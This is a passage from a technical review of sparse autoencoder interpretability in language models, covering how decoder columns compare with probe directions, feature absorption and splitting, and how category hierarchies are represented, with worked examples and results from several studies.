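If *δ* = 8*σ*, the cosine is 0.5, so even a decoder column that pointed exactly along the true direction would only just reach the audit's cut-off. Raising the cosine to 0.9 would take about 100 prompts in each group.

The same estimate would be an excellent detector. On new prompts, the average scores of the two groups would differ by 8*σ* × 0.5 = 4*σ*, which gives an AUC of 0.998. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is about detection, and probes trained on a few positive examples can detect a concept reliably even when they point far from its direction.

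If the hidden states vary in only 100 dimensions, the noise is smaller and the cosine with the true direction rises to 0.85. But chance matches are also closer in fewer dimensions, so the audit isn't necessarily more reliable. One check is to estimate each direction twice, from separate sets of prompts. The cosine between the two estimates is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true direction, so if the estimates have a cosine of 0.25 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction.

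Noise may also explain the collisions. When hidden states vary mostly along a few directions, the noise in all 83 estimates lies mainly along those directions, whatever the concept. A decoder column near one of them would be the closest match for many concepts, and with either sign, because the noise is equally likely to point either way. Latent 14149 fits this description. In another batch, Bal used the same eight sentences for many countries and changed only the names. This produced more collisions and fewer matches, which also suggests that the choice of prompts matters. If latent 14149 were still a common match after the labels had been shuffled, the collisions would be weak evidence of how the SAE represents astronomy or law.

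The audit therefore can't show whether the SAE lacks a direction for beekeeping or the estimate of that direction is poor. Its low match rate applies only to this procedure on one layer of one small model.

### Opposite concepts that share a latent

Bal first tried the method on a toy network whose true directions are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 well and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's hidden states and used a stricter cut-off of 0.90 for a match.

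The network stored some features as opposites, such as features 1 and 8, which have a cosine of −0.9998. If feature 1 is (1, 0), feature 8 is about (−1, 0). A latent whose encoder row and decoder column are both (1, 0) fires at 1 for feature 1, but its dot product with feature 8 is about −1, which the ReLU replaces with zero. A researcher can still use the latent to write feature 8 by setting its strength to −1.

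A single latent can change the output for two features but detect only one of them, as latent 78 did. It fired on every sample that contained feature 1 and on none of 500 samples that contained only feature 8. Switching it off changed the output for feature 1 about 535 times as much as the average output for the other features, and had no effect on feature 8. But when Bal forced its strength to be negative, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the others changed.

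In the first run, 17 of 22 features in an SAE with *k* = 13 had a closest latent that never fired for them. Bal's abstract presents this 77% as a share of the features that passed the cut-off. But it includes every feature's closest latent, however poor the match, and SAEs of this kind matched only 11% of the features on average. A re-run with stricter control of the software gave different SAEs and much lower figures:

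| SAE | Features or concepts with a match | Matching latent never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network, *k* = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, *k* = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 | 1 |

All five silent matches in the toy re-run involved opposite features, with cosines between −0.986 and −0.9998, so a rule that kept the sign would have rejected them. The search also returns only the column with the largest absolute cosine, so it would miss a separate latent for feature 8 even if that latent had a cosine of +0.999. The toy experiment is therefore a good reason to keep the sign and check that a latent fires, but it doesn't prove that the SAE had no latent for these features.

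### Where labels and latents agree

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a set of directions from labels and used it as a benchmark for SAEs. They studied sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone whose name GPT-2 small has to predict. The labels were the two names and the order in which they first appear. The resulting supervised dictionary has a vector for each value of each label. These vectors reconstructed the relevant activations well enough for the model to do the task, and swapping a few of them changed the model's answer in the intended way.

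They then tested SAEs trained on the same sentences or on general web text. For each prompt, an algorithm chose which latents to remove and which to add so that the activation resembled that of a prompt with, say, a different name. This test doesn't require any latent to match a label. Both kinds of SAE had latents that corresponded to the labels, but neither controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary. The SAEs trained on the task needed fewer changes than those trained on web text.

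The task-trained SAEs had two problems. When an activation contained two labels of slightly different strength, they tended to learn only the stronger one. They also tended to split a label with two values, such as the order of the names, among many latents with no clear meaning. Either problem would produce a low cosine in an audit like Bal's. A concept can be fully present in an SAE without closely matching any single decoder column. For example, if a concept direction is the sum of *m* perpendicular decoder columns in equal amounts, its cosine with each of them is 1/√*m*, which is 0.5 for four columns and 0.29 for twelve.

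Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, allowed for this by looking for combinations of columns. They studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also takes images, using classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For 50 random pairs of classes, they subtracted the average hidden state for the first class from the average for the second. Adding this difference to the hidden states of an image from the first class made the model describe the second. When they steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic.

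They approximated each direction with a weighted sum of SAE decoder columns, searching for a high cosine and few non-zero weights, which could be positive or negative. Fewer than 100 of the 32,768 columns gave a good approximation, and sums of 20 columns steered the model about as well as the original directions. The columns with positive weights belonged to latents that fired on images of the target class, and those with negative weights belonged to latents that fired on the other class. This is good evidence that labels and an SAE can identify the same content.

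Random vectors were much harder to approximate. If the decoder columns behave like random vectors, combining the 20 closest to a random vector in 4,096 dimensions gives a cosine of only about 0.26 with that vector, and combining the 100 closest gives about 0.5. But an SAE learns to rebuild real hidden states from a few columns, so the difference between any two groups of images should be easier to approximate than a random vector. The difference between two random groups of images would be a better baseline.

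### Class names as directions

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, looked for agreement without training a probe. They used each attention head's output for a class name, such as "France", as the direction for that class, and compared it with the head's outputs for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86% to 98% of Llama-3-8B's heads, across four sets of classes, the output for a class name was more similar on average to those for descriptions of its own class than to those for descriptions of other classes.

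They also trained an SAE on each head's outputs, using only the descriptions. For four classes of animals, they compared the 32 latents that fired most strongly on the class name with the 32 that fired most often on its descriptions. The two lists shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Since the class names were not in the SAEs' training data, the overlap suggests that names and descriptions have much in common.

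It is less clear how much of the overlap is specific to the class. A latent that fires on any animal, or on any short phrase, would add to all four counts. Comparing the latents for "mammal" with those for descriptions of fish would help test this, but Saurez and colleagues give counts only for matching classes. The overlap also doesn't show that a decoder column points along the class direction, because it only measures when latents fire.

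A further test used the class names to classify the descriptions. On six classes of animals, accuracy for the best head in Llama-3-8B was 84% using the head's outputs and 92% using the SAE's latents. On six emotions, it was 52% using the outputs and 38% using the latents, so the SAE sometimes loses useful information. In GPT-2 small, both methods classified only 25–27% of the animals correctly, compared with 17% for guessing. These figures are all for the best head, so some of the accuracy may be luck.

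Saurez and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why probes and SAEs work. It says that any concept the model communicates through a linear map must occupy a subspace that is the same in every context. But their definition of such a concept already requires a fixed vector *w* for which

$$w \cdot h(c) = g(\text{value of the concept in } c)$$

holds in every context *c*, where *h*(*c*) is the hidden state and *g* is some function. This vector is a perfect linear probe. The theorem therefore assumes that a linear probe can read the concept, which is what it was supposed to explain.

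The theorem also doesn't identify a write direction. The proof splits each hidden state into a relevant part, which gives the same score as the whole, and a remainder perpendicular to *w*. Many such splits exist, contrary to the proof's statement that there is only one. In the earlier example with food and colour, "red apple" was (1.6, 0.8) and the exact food probe was (1, −0.75), which gives a score of 1. One split is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8), where the relevant part is the true food direction. Another is (0.64, −0.48) + (0.96, 1.28), where the relevant part points along the probe. Both remainders are perpendicular to the probe, so the theorem doesn't determine which direction a decoder column should have.

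A second theorem states that the hidden state of "France" is proportional to the direction for France, but its proof assumes that everything else in the hidden state is small. The paper's classifier avoids this assumption by first subtracting the average over all the class names, which removes what they share, such as being a country. Image results also suggest limits. Rajaram and colleagues found that directions made from the text of class names steered LLaVA-NeXT's image descriptions no better than random vectors did.

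An experiment in the same paper is more informative than the theorems. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear network. In one run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. In other runs, the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, and the probe succeeded. These results support the idea that a linear output layer encourages linearly readable answers. They are weaker evidence that a category such as food is linearly readable in a middle layer, since a language model rarely has to output the category itself.

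### Three kinds of similarity

A decoder column can resemble a concept direction even if its latent fires at the wrong times. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, make this precise for pairs of latents. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their columns. Activation similarity measures how much they fire together:

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{E[z_j^2]\;E[z_k^2]}}$$

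Here *z* is a latent's strength and *E* is the average over inputs. To measure causal similarity, we remove each latent's contribution from the hidden state, record how the model's output changes on each input, and compare the two sets of changes.

They proved that decoder and activation similarity can vary independently, even when the SAE rebuilds every hidden state exactly. For example, one latent might add the food direction in recipes and another might add the same direction in novels, giving them a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. An SAE could also represent the food direction, (1, 1), with two latents that always fire together and add (1, 0) and (0, 1). These latents have an activation similarity of 1 and a decoder similarity of 0.

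If the rest of the model acts as a fixed linear map *J*, causal similarity is a product:

$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho_{jk} \times \cos(J w_j,\, J w_k)$$

The second factor compares the effects of the two columns *w* on the output. Because a cosine is at most 1 in size, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity. The recipe and novel latents therefore have a causal similarity of 0, even though each has the same effect when it fires. The map can also turn perpendicular columns into the same change in output, so a low decoder similarity doesn't guarantee different effects. Real models are nonlinear, so the product is only an approximation for small changes.

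Zhang and Wang found a pair much like the recipe and novel latents in an SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Pythia-160M. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder columns have a cosine of 0.74, but their encoder rows have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, and only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each column, scaled to the same length, in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of "aim", and the two patterns of change had a cosine of 0.94.

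If each of these latents always fires at the same strength, their activation similarity is 7/√(316 × 57) = 0.05. By the product formula, their causal similarity is then at most 0.05, although adding either one's column has nearly the same effect. The results differ because the formula compares the latents' effects in the texts where they naturally fire, while the experiment compares the effects of their columns in the same place.

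Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. Across the SAEs they examined, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder columns fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly where the other did. Sparsity helps explain why the encoder rows can differ. A row close to the dominant mean direction would make its latent fire on nearly every token, so encoder rows stay almost perpendicular to the mean. Decoder columns don't have this restriction.

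Complete disagreement is probably uncommon, however. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched Gemma Scope latents with those of a separately trained SAE, once by decoder columns and once by encoder rows. Most latents with a close match in one comparison also had a close match in the other, and a smaller group matched different latents in the two comparisons.

Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point, and allowed one latent to correspond to several in another SAE. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents from different SAEs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". Nearly 99% of the smaller latent's activity corresponded to the larger one, but this covered only 55% of the larger one's activity. In three larger models, the latents that contributed the weakest 10% of total activity accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement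 between SAEs. A strong latent for a common category may therefore be easier to reproduce than a weak one for a rare category.

These measures also apply to a probe and a latent. We can take the cosine between the difference of means and the decoder column, correlate the probe's scores with the latent's strength, and compare the effects of adding each vector to the same hidden states. Close agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee close agreement on the others.

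### Writing a direction as a sum of decoder features

When no single column matches a probe direction, it is tempting to pass the direction through the SAE's encoder and see which latents fire. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why the result can be misleading. They used a difference of means for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts in Gemma 2-2B. Then they passed both this vector and a vector of zeros through a Gemma Scope encoder. Four of the five strongest latents were the same:

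| Latent | Strength for corrigibility | Strength for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The zero vector contains no concept, so the latent strengths the encoder assigns to it come only from the encoder's constants. Those constants are large because they offset a default component that all hidden states share. For latent 4888, this component contributes a large negative number, and a constant of about +86 cancels it. Subtracting one average hidden state from another removes the default component, but the encoder still adds the constant.

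Suppose the default component contributes −86 and the concept contributes 2. A normal hidden state with the concept gives −86 + 2 + 86 = 2, which is correct. The difference of means gives 2 + 86 = 88 instead of 2. Making it ten times longer gives 20 + 86 = 106 instead of 20, so rescaling doesn't solve the problem.

The encoder also can't return negative strengths. A direction for food minus body parts needs a positive amount of food and a negative amount of body parts, but the encoder would return zero for body parts. This problem affects 51.2% of the latents that fired on the corrigibility prompts, because they were stronger on the negative examples. A negative amount of one latent can also make the encoder falsely return a positive strength for another latent that points in nearly the opposite direction. Latent 14004 fired mainly on the negative examples, and its direction has a cosine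 of −0.82 with that of latent 3517. The corrigibility vector therefore activated latent 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

Another method, used by Rajaram and colleagues, ignores the encoder and searches for a weighted sum of decoder columns that is close to the direction. This avoids the constants and allows negative weights. But an SAE has more decoder columns than dimensions, so many different sums can give the same vector. For example, a negative amount of latent 14004 is similar to a positive amount of latent 3517, and the two suggest different interpretations. Preferring sums with few columns narrows the choice, but the selected latents may still not be the ones the SAE uses for the concept.

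Searches for a small set of decoder columns that reproduces a steering direction have had varied results. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes an attempt to rebuild a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The sum of three features' decoder columns had a weaker effect than the original direction, but it didn't produce the nonsense that the original did at high strength. One of the three features seemed to respond to repeated phrases and another to multiple-choice answers, so the original direction may have contained more than sycophancy. The same search on two Gemma models found no small set of columns that reproduced the effect.

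Mayne and colleagues suggest passing the original hidden states through the SAE and subtracting afterwards. For food, the researcher would average each latent's strength over the food words and over the other words. Since each hidden state is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error *r*, the difference of means is exactly:

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \sum_i \left(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right) w_i + \left(\bar r_+ - \bar r_-\right)$$

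The encoder now receives only normal hidden states, and the weights in the sum can be negative. If one weight is much larger than the rest and the error is small, the difference of means will lie close to a single decoder column. If many weights are similar in size, no single column will match it closely, even though the SAE represents the whole direction.

The error term matters because a small error in each hidden state can still be large compared with the difference between two averages. Mayne and colleagues left the method for future work. They proposed to test whether the sum steers the model as the original direction does, which would show whether the error contains anything the model needs.

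## Does one decoder feature cover a whole category such as food or body parts?

One decoder feature often covers only part of a category, because of feature splitting or feature absorption. In feature splitting, a small SAE has one food latent, while a larger SAE has separate latents for fruit, vegetables and drinks. In feature absorption, the food latent remains but stays at zero on some foods, such as "apple", because narrower latents fire on them instead. Splitting is fairly easy to spot because the narrower latents have recognisable meanings. Absorption is harder to spot because every text on which the food latent fires is about food.

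### Why sparsity favours a silent food latent

Suppose that the concepts food, fruit and apple each add a vector of length 1 to the hidden state, and that the three vectors are perpendicular to each other. The hidden state for "bread" includes only the food vector, so it is (1, 0, 0). The one for "pear" also includes the fruit vector, so it is (1, 1, 0), and the one for "apple" includes all three, so it is (1, 1, 1). The SAE has one latent each for food, fruit and apple, and none for "pear".

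The three decoder columns could be the three directions. Or the fruit column could include food, as (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the apple column could include both food and fruit, as (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Both sets of columns rebuild all three words exactly, but with different strengths, which the L1 penalty adds up. The table lists the strengths in the order food, fruit, apple.

| Word | Strengths with separate columns | Sum | Strengths with absorption | Sum |
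|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Pear | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 1.41, 0 | 1.41 |
| Apple | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0, 0, 1.73 | 1.73 |

Absorption gives the lower loss however small the penalty is, so adjusting *λ* doesn't prevent it. Counting active latents instead of adding up their strengths doesn't help either, because "apple" needs three active latents with separate columns and only one with absorption. A TopK SAE can use the other two to represent something else about the word.

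With an encoder row such as (1, −1, 0), the food latent is 1 for "bread" and 0 for "pear" and "apple". Its decoder column is still exactly the food direction, so the column would have a cosine of 1 with a known food direction even though the latent misses two of the three foods. The hidden states still contain the food direction for all three words, and a probe along (1, 0, 0) gives 1 for each.

A sparse autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by including the food direction in the "apple" latent's decoder column, because everything that contains "apple" also contains "food". Red things often aren't food, so a "red" latent that included the food direction would wrongly add it to the reconstruction for a fire engine.

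Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect absorption and reproduced it in a toy model. They built artificial 50-dimensional hidden states from four perpendicular features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's column became a combination of both directions. The other two latents were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

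### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2-2B, using categories such as "starts with S". Unlike food, such a category leaves no doubt about which words belong to it. They gave the model prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a logistic probe for each of the 26 letters on the hidden states at the new word, using 80% of the words. For each probe, they then found the latent with the closest encoder row in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

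In every SAE, the letter latents had a lower F1 than the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, a letter latent was usually right when it fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents per token, it fired on more of the right words but also on wrong ones.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a good detector of "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount along the probe direction.

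Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. This could have happened because the model had lost the information about which word to spell. To check, Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the column that lay along the S probe and repeated the test. The latent no longer had a significant effect, which is good evidence that it had absorbed "starts with S".

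They measured splitting by training a probe on the *k* best latents for a letter. If adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the letter as split. In one SAE, L split into one latent for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with a capital "L". This split is harmless for most purposes because the two latents together still cover the letter.

The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but that the SAE represents through an absorbing latent. For a word to count, all of the letter's own latents must be inactive, and removing one other latent must affect the spelling much more than removing any of the rest. That latent's column must also have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no clear pattern across layers. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds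 of published ones and the L1 and TopK SAEs trained for the study on other models.

The cosine requirement is weak. In Gemma 2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random column would pass it about one time in nine, so the measure relies mostly on the effect of removing a latent. The measure may count some words that the model had lost track of, a possibility the extra check ruled out for "short". But it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed role or the letter latent fires weakly, and Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer.

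### SAE designs that keep broad latents active

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption because the first part of its list of latents must reconstruct the hidden state on its own. Suppose that this part contains the food latent but not those for fruit and apple. On "apple", its squared error is 2 if the food latent fires at 1 and 3 if it doesn't fire. The designer can weigh this increase in error against the gain in sparsity.

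Other designs build a hierarchy into the network. One combines a high-level SAE with several lower-level "expert" SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026) presents another and measures absorption and splitting in the same way as Chanin and colleagues. It treats a latent as representing a letter if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is low, because a latent that never fires wrongly can pass it while missing almost three-quarters of the letter's words.

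Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared several SAE designs on visual data. They distinguish hard absorption, in which the broad latent does not fire when the narrow one does, from soft absorption, in which the broad latent fires more weakly as the narrow one fires more strongly. They detect the hard form by measuring how often the broad latent is active when the narrow one is active, and the soft form by measuring how well the two latents' activation strengths correlate. The SAEs contained sensible broad and narrow concepts, but both forms of absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies.

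The L1 penalty also rewards soft absorption. If a word contains only food and apple, each at strength 1, the activations add up to 2 when the two concepts have separate columns. If the apple column includes half of the food direction, the food latent fires at 0.5 and the apple latent at 1.12, for a total of 1.62. Full absorption lowers the total to 1.41. A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't reward the halfway stage, because both latents are still active.

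### Categories as vectors

Absorption is a fault of the SAE, so the hidden states could still contain a single direction for food. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied how such a direction should relate to the directions for narrower categories. They extended their earlier definition of a concept direction, which required a natural contrast such as male and female, to categories without one, such as animal.

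In this account, a category is a vector with a definite length, and the difference between a narrower category and a broader one is perpendicular to the broader one. In the food example, fruit minus food is (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to food. Every food therefore has the same projection onto the food vector, and changing "bird" into "fish" doesn't change the projection onto the animal vector. The members of a simple category form a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, and a later version added LLaMA-3. As before, they used the model's output vectors, not the hidden states of the middle layers.

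According to the blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the objection that such perpendicularity appears almost everywhere also applies here. A short calculation shows how this can happen for nested categories. If 20 unrelated words have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1, we can call all 20 a category and any five of them a subcategory, and represent each group by the average of its vectors. The category's average has a dot product of 1/20 with both itself and the subcategory's average. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly perpendicular to the category's average, even though the words have nothing in common.

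Researchers sometimes compare the true pairs with pairs with shuffled broader categories. The meaningless hierarchy would pass this test too, because replacing the 20 words in the example with 20 different ones changes the cosine from 0 to −0.45. A better control would keep the nesting and fill the groups with random words. It would also help to test whether a vector made from some foods gives the expected projection for foods left out of it.

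### Where the hierarchy might come from

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart trace the geometry to how often words appear near each other. They found that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more, after correcting for how common each word is. In their example of plants and animals, this corrected co-occurrence falls roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of steps between two words in the tree, so each extra step multiplies it by about 0.29.

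This is enough to make broad categories stand out. Suppose "apple" and "pear" are two steps apart under fruit, "carrot" and "leek" are two steps apart under vegetable, and any fruit is four steps from any vegetable. The formula gives an association of 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.17 within each group and 0.01 between groups. Word vectors built from these numbers have a larger variance along the direction that separates fruit from vegetables (2.11) than along those that separate "apple" from "pear" or "carrot" from "leek" (1.80).

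Nava and Wyart proved that this order from broad to narrow holds for regular trees whenever the association is positive and falls with distance. They checked it on up to 5,000 small trees for each of many WordNet categories. Word vectors built from co-occurrence counts and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones did. Vectors calculated from the formula alone also approximately passed the perpendicularity test, so perpendicularity is weak evidence that a language model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. The theory doesn't cover ambiguous words or explain how a transformer changes these vectors from layer to layer.

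### From a member to its category

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the middle layers and included names that span several tokens. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", they used a linear map to approximate how the model computes the hidden state of "Japan" from that of "Osaka". Applying an approximate inverse of the map to the hidden state of "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of the "Osaka" hidden state. They learned separate maps for each level of the hierarchy and each of five domains (locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics), which don't include food or body parts.

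The tests of the maps used branches left out of training, such as Asia and Africa after training on the other continents, and only facts that the model already knew. On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from the maps picked the right parent more often than the average hidden state of its members or a linear classifier. They were also better at changing the model's answer, for example from India to Japan for the city of Silvassa. The table gives the range across the five domains.

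| Method | Correct parent | Successful change of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of members | 29–47% | 5–42% |
| Linear classifier | 36–72% | 20–58% |
| Linear map | 52–93% | 35–67% |

The average does badly partly because it doesn't subtract the mean of the non-members, so it still contains everything that the members share with other words.

Maps with 150 to 250 dimensions worked best in models with several thousand dimensions. A single category may take up fewer, because a map has to separate many parents at once, and the location data contains 263 countries and territories. Directions learned in one domain often picked the right parents in another, but they were much worse at changing the model's answer there. A food direction learned from a hierarchy of animals might therefore detect foods without being useful for steering.

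### Do sets of latents follow human categories?

Even if no single latent covers food, the whole set of latents that fire on a word might reveal its category. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tests this with categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical each member was of its category. People consider a robin, for example, a more typical bird than a penguin.

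The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, and a Gemma Scope 2 SAE with about 16,000 latents. Bolik and colleagues put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents fired on the word. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents that fired on both, divided by the number that fired on at least one. If 100 latents fire on "apple", 100 fire on "bread" and 50 fire on both, the similarity is 50/150 = 0.33. For comparison, they computed the cosine similarity between the words' hidden states.

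They then grouped the words by similarity and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the best layer, the hidden states scored 0.47 and the SAE scored 0.42. The table gives each model's best-layer score, or a range of scores if the model had several SAEs.

| Model | Hidden states | Sets of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
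| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Overall, the sets of SAE latents did not recover human categories better than the hidden states did. On the three largest Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than the hidden states, but each of these models had six SAEs, and picking the best of six favours the SAEs.

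The method counts every active latent equally, including those for grammar or spelling, and ignores how strongly each one fires. An autoencoder with an excellent food latent could therefore still score poorly. Comparing hidden states by cosine has the same problem, because the cosine also mixes all concepts together. The input embeddings of these models scored only 0.06 to 0.12 in this test, although detectors in Nalagatla's study identified categories almost perfectly from the embeddings of the models used there.

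Neither the SAE nor the hidden states captured how typical people consider each member of a category. Bolik and colleagues ranked each category's members by their similarity to the category's name. If this similarity reflected typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most categories, the correlation between the SAE's ranking and human ratings was close to zero, and the hidden states did little better. The SAE's rankings were closer to the hidden states' rankings than to people's. However, a category's name may be a poor stand-in for its typical member, and using the average of all the members instead might have given a different result.

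### The yellow shovel

If latents stood for separate concepts, putting "yellow" before "shovel" should activate new latents on "shovel" and leave the old ones active, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, putting up to five adjectives before each. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the noun alone stopped firing, and more stopped as adjectives were added. When the researchers combined two concepts in artificial data made from known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly did keep the old latents active.

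In the small Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were close to zero at the noun, rather than pushed far into negative values by the adjective. Absorption could explain some losses, if a latent for yellow tools replaced a general one for tools. But Matryoshka SAEs, which should suffer less from absorption, showed similar trends to the others, so absorption is probably not the main cause.

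Some latents may be correct to stop firing when an adjective is added. For example, a latent that responds to nouns directly after "a" should fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". Context also changes the hidden state, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that the same change of context moves different words in different directions. For a category such as tools, the more useful test would be to select a tool latent in advance and check whether it still fires on "yellow shovel".

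### Broad latents that return in large SAEs

Peng and colleagues argue in their atomic-features paper that splitting and absorption should disappear in SAEs that are large enough and allow enough active latents. They assume that each vector is a sum of at most *K* directions from one fixed set, called atoms. They prove that if every combination of *K* atoms can occur, no other set is as efficient. Any smaller set that describes every vector exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some vectors.

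An SAE with fewer latents than there are atoms can't learn them all. According to what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, it learns the most common ones, and larger SAEs keep these and add rarer ones. Let *p_i* be the share of texts that contain atom *i*, and *T*(*m*) the sum of these shares for all but the *m* most common atoms. An SAE with *m* latents recovers atom *i* if:

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

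The constant *C* doesn't depend on the number of latents or atoms. The SAE must also use the right *K* and come close to the lowest possible loss, and for any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common atom falls as 1/*i*², the guarantee covers a number of atoms that grows only as the square root of *m*, the number of latents. For 4,096 latents, that is about 64 multiplied by an unknown constant. In SAEs of this size, 70% of directions reappeared in every larger SAE, which is far more than the theorem requires. Between 26% and 59% of directions also had a match in SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results support the theory, but the theorem alone does not imply them.

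Food and apple break the last condition, since apple never occurs without food. Peng and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that fire at the right times, but not that their columns are the true directions, because the same vector has several descriptions:

$$z_f f + z_a a = (z_f + \lambda z_a)\,f + z_a\,(a - \lambda f)$$

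Here *f* and *a* are the food and apple directions, and *z_f* and *z_a* are their strengths. With *λ* = 0.5, the apple column contains a negative amount of the food direction, and the food latent fires more strongly to compensate. Both latents still fire on the right texts.

Absorption is the case *λ* = −1, where the food latent's strength becomes *z_f* − *z_a*. If both strengths are always 1, as in the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the difference is zero and the food latent does not fire. If apple sometimes has strength 2 while food has strength 1, the food latent would have to fire at −1, which is impossible. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent, which rules out exact absorption. Their theorem also fixes the number of latents that may fire and does not reward using fewer, whereas the L1 penalty always does. Whether absorption happens in a real model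 depends on how these strengths vary and how tightly the SAE limits them.

They use pets to illustrate the effect of SAE size. An SAE with only one latent for pets learns a mixture that fires on all of them. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. So the broad latent should disappear at medium sizes and return at larger ones.

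This happened for words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the broad "a" latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing words, and their decoder columns included part of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts. In the largest SAE, the broad latent and the narrow ones fired together.

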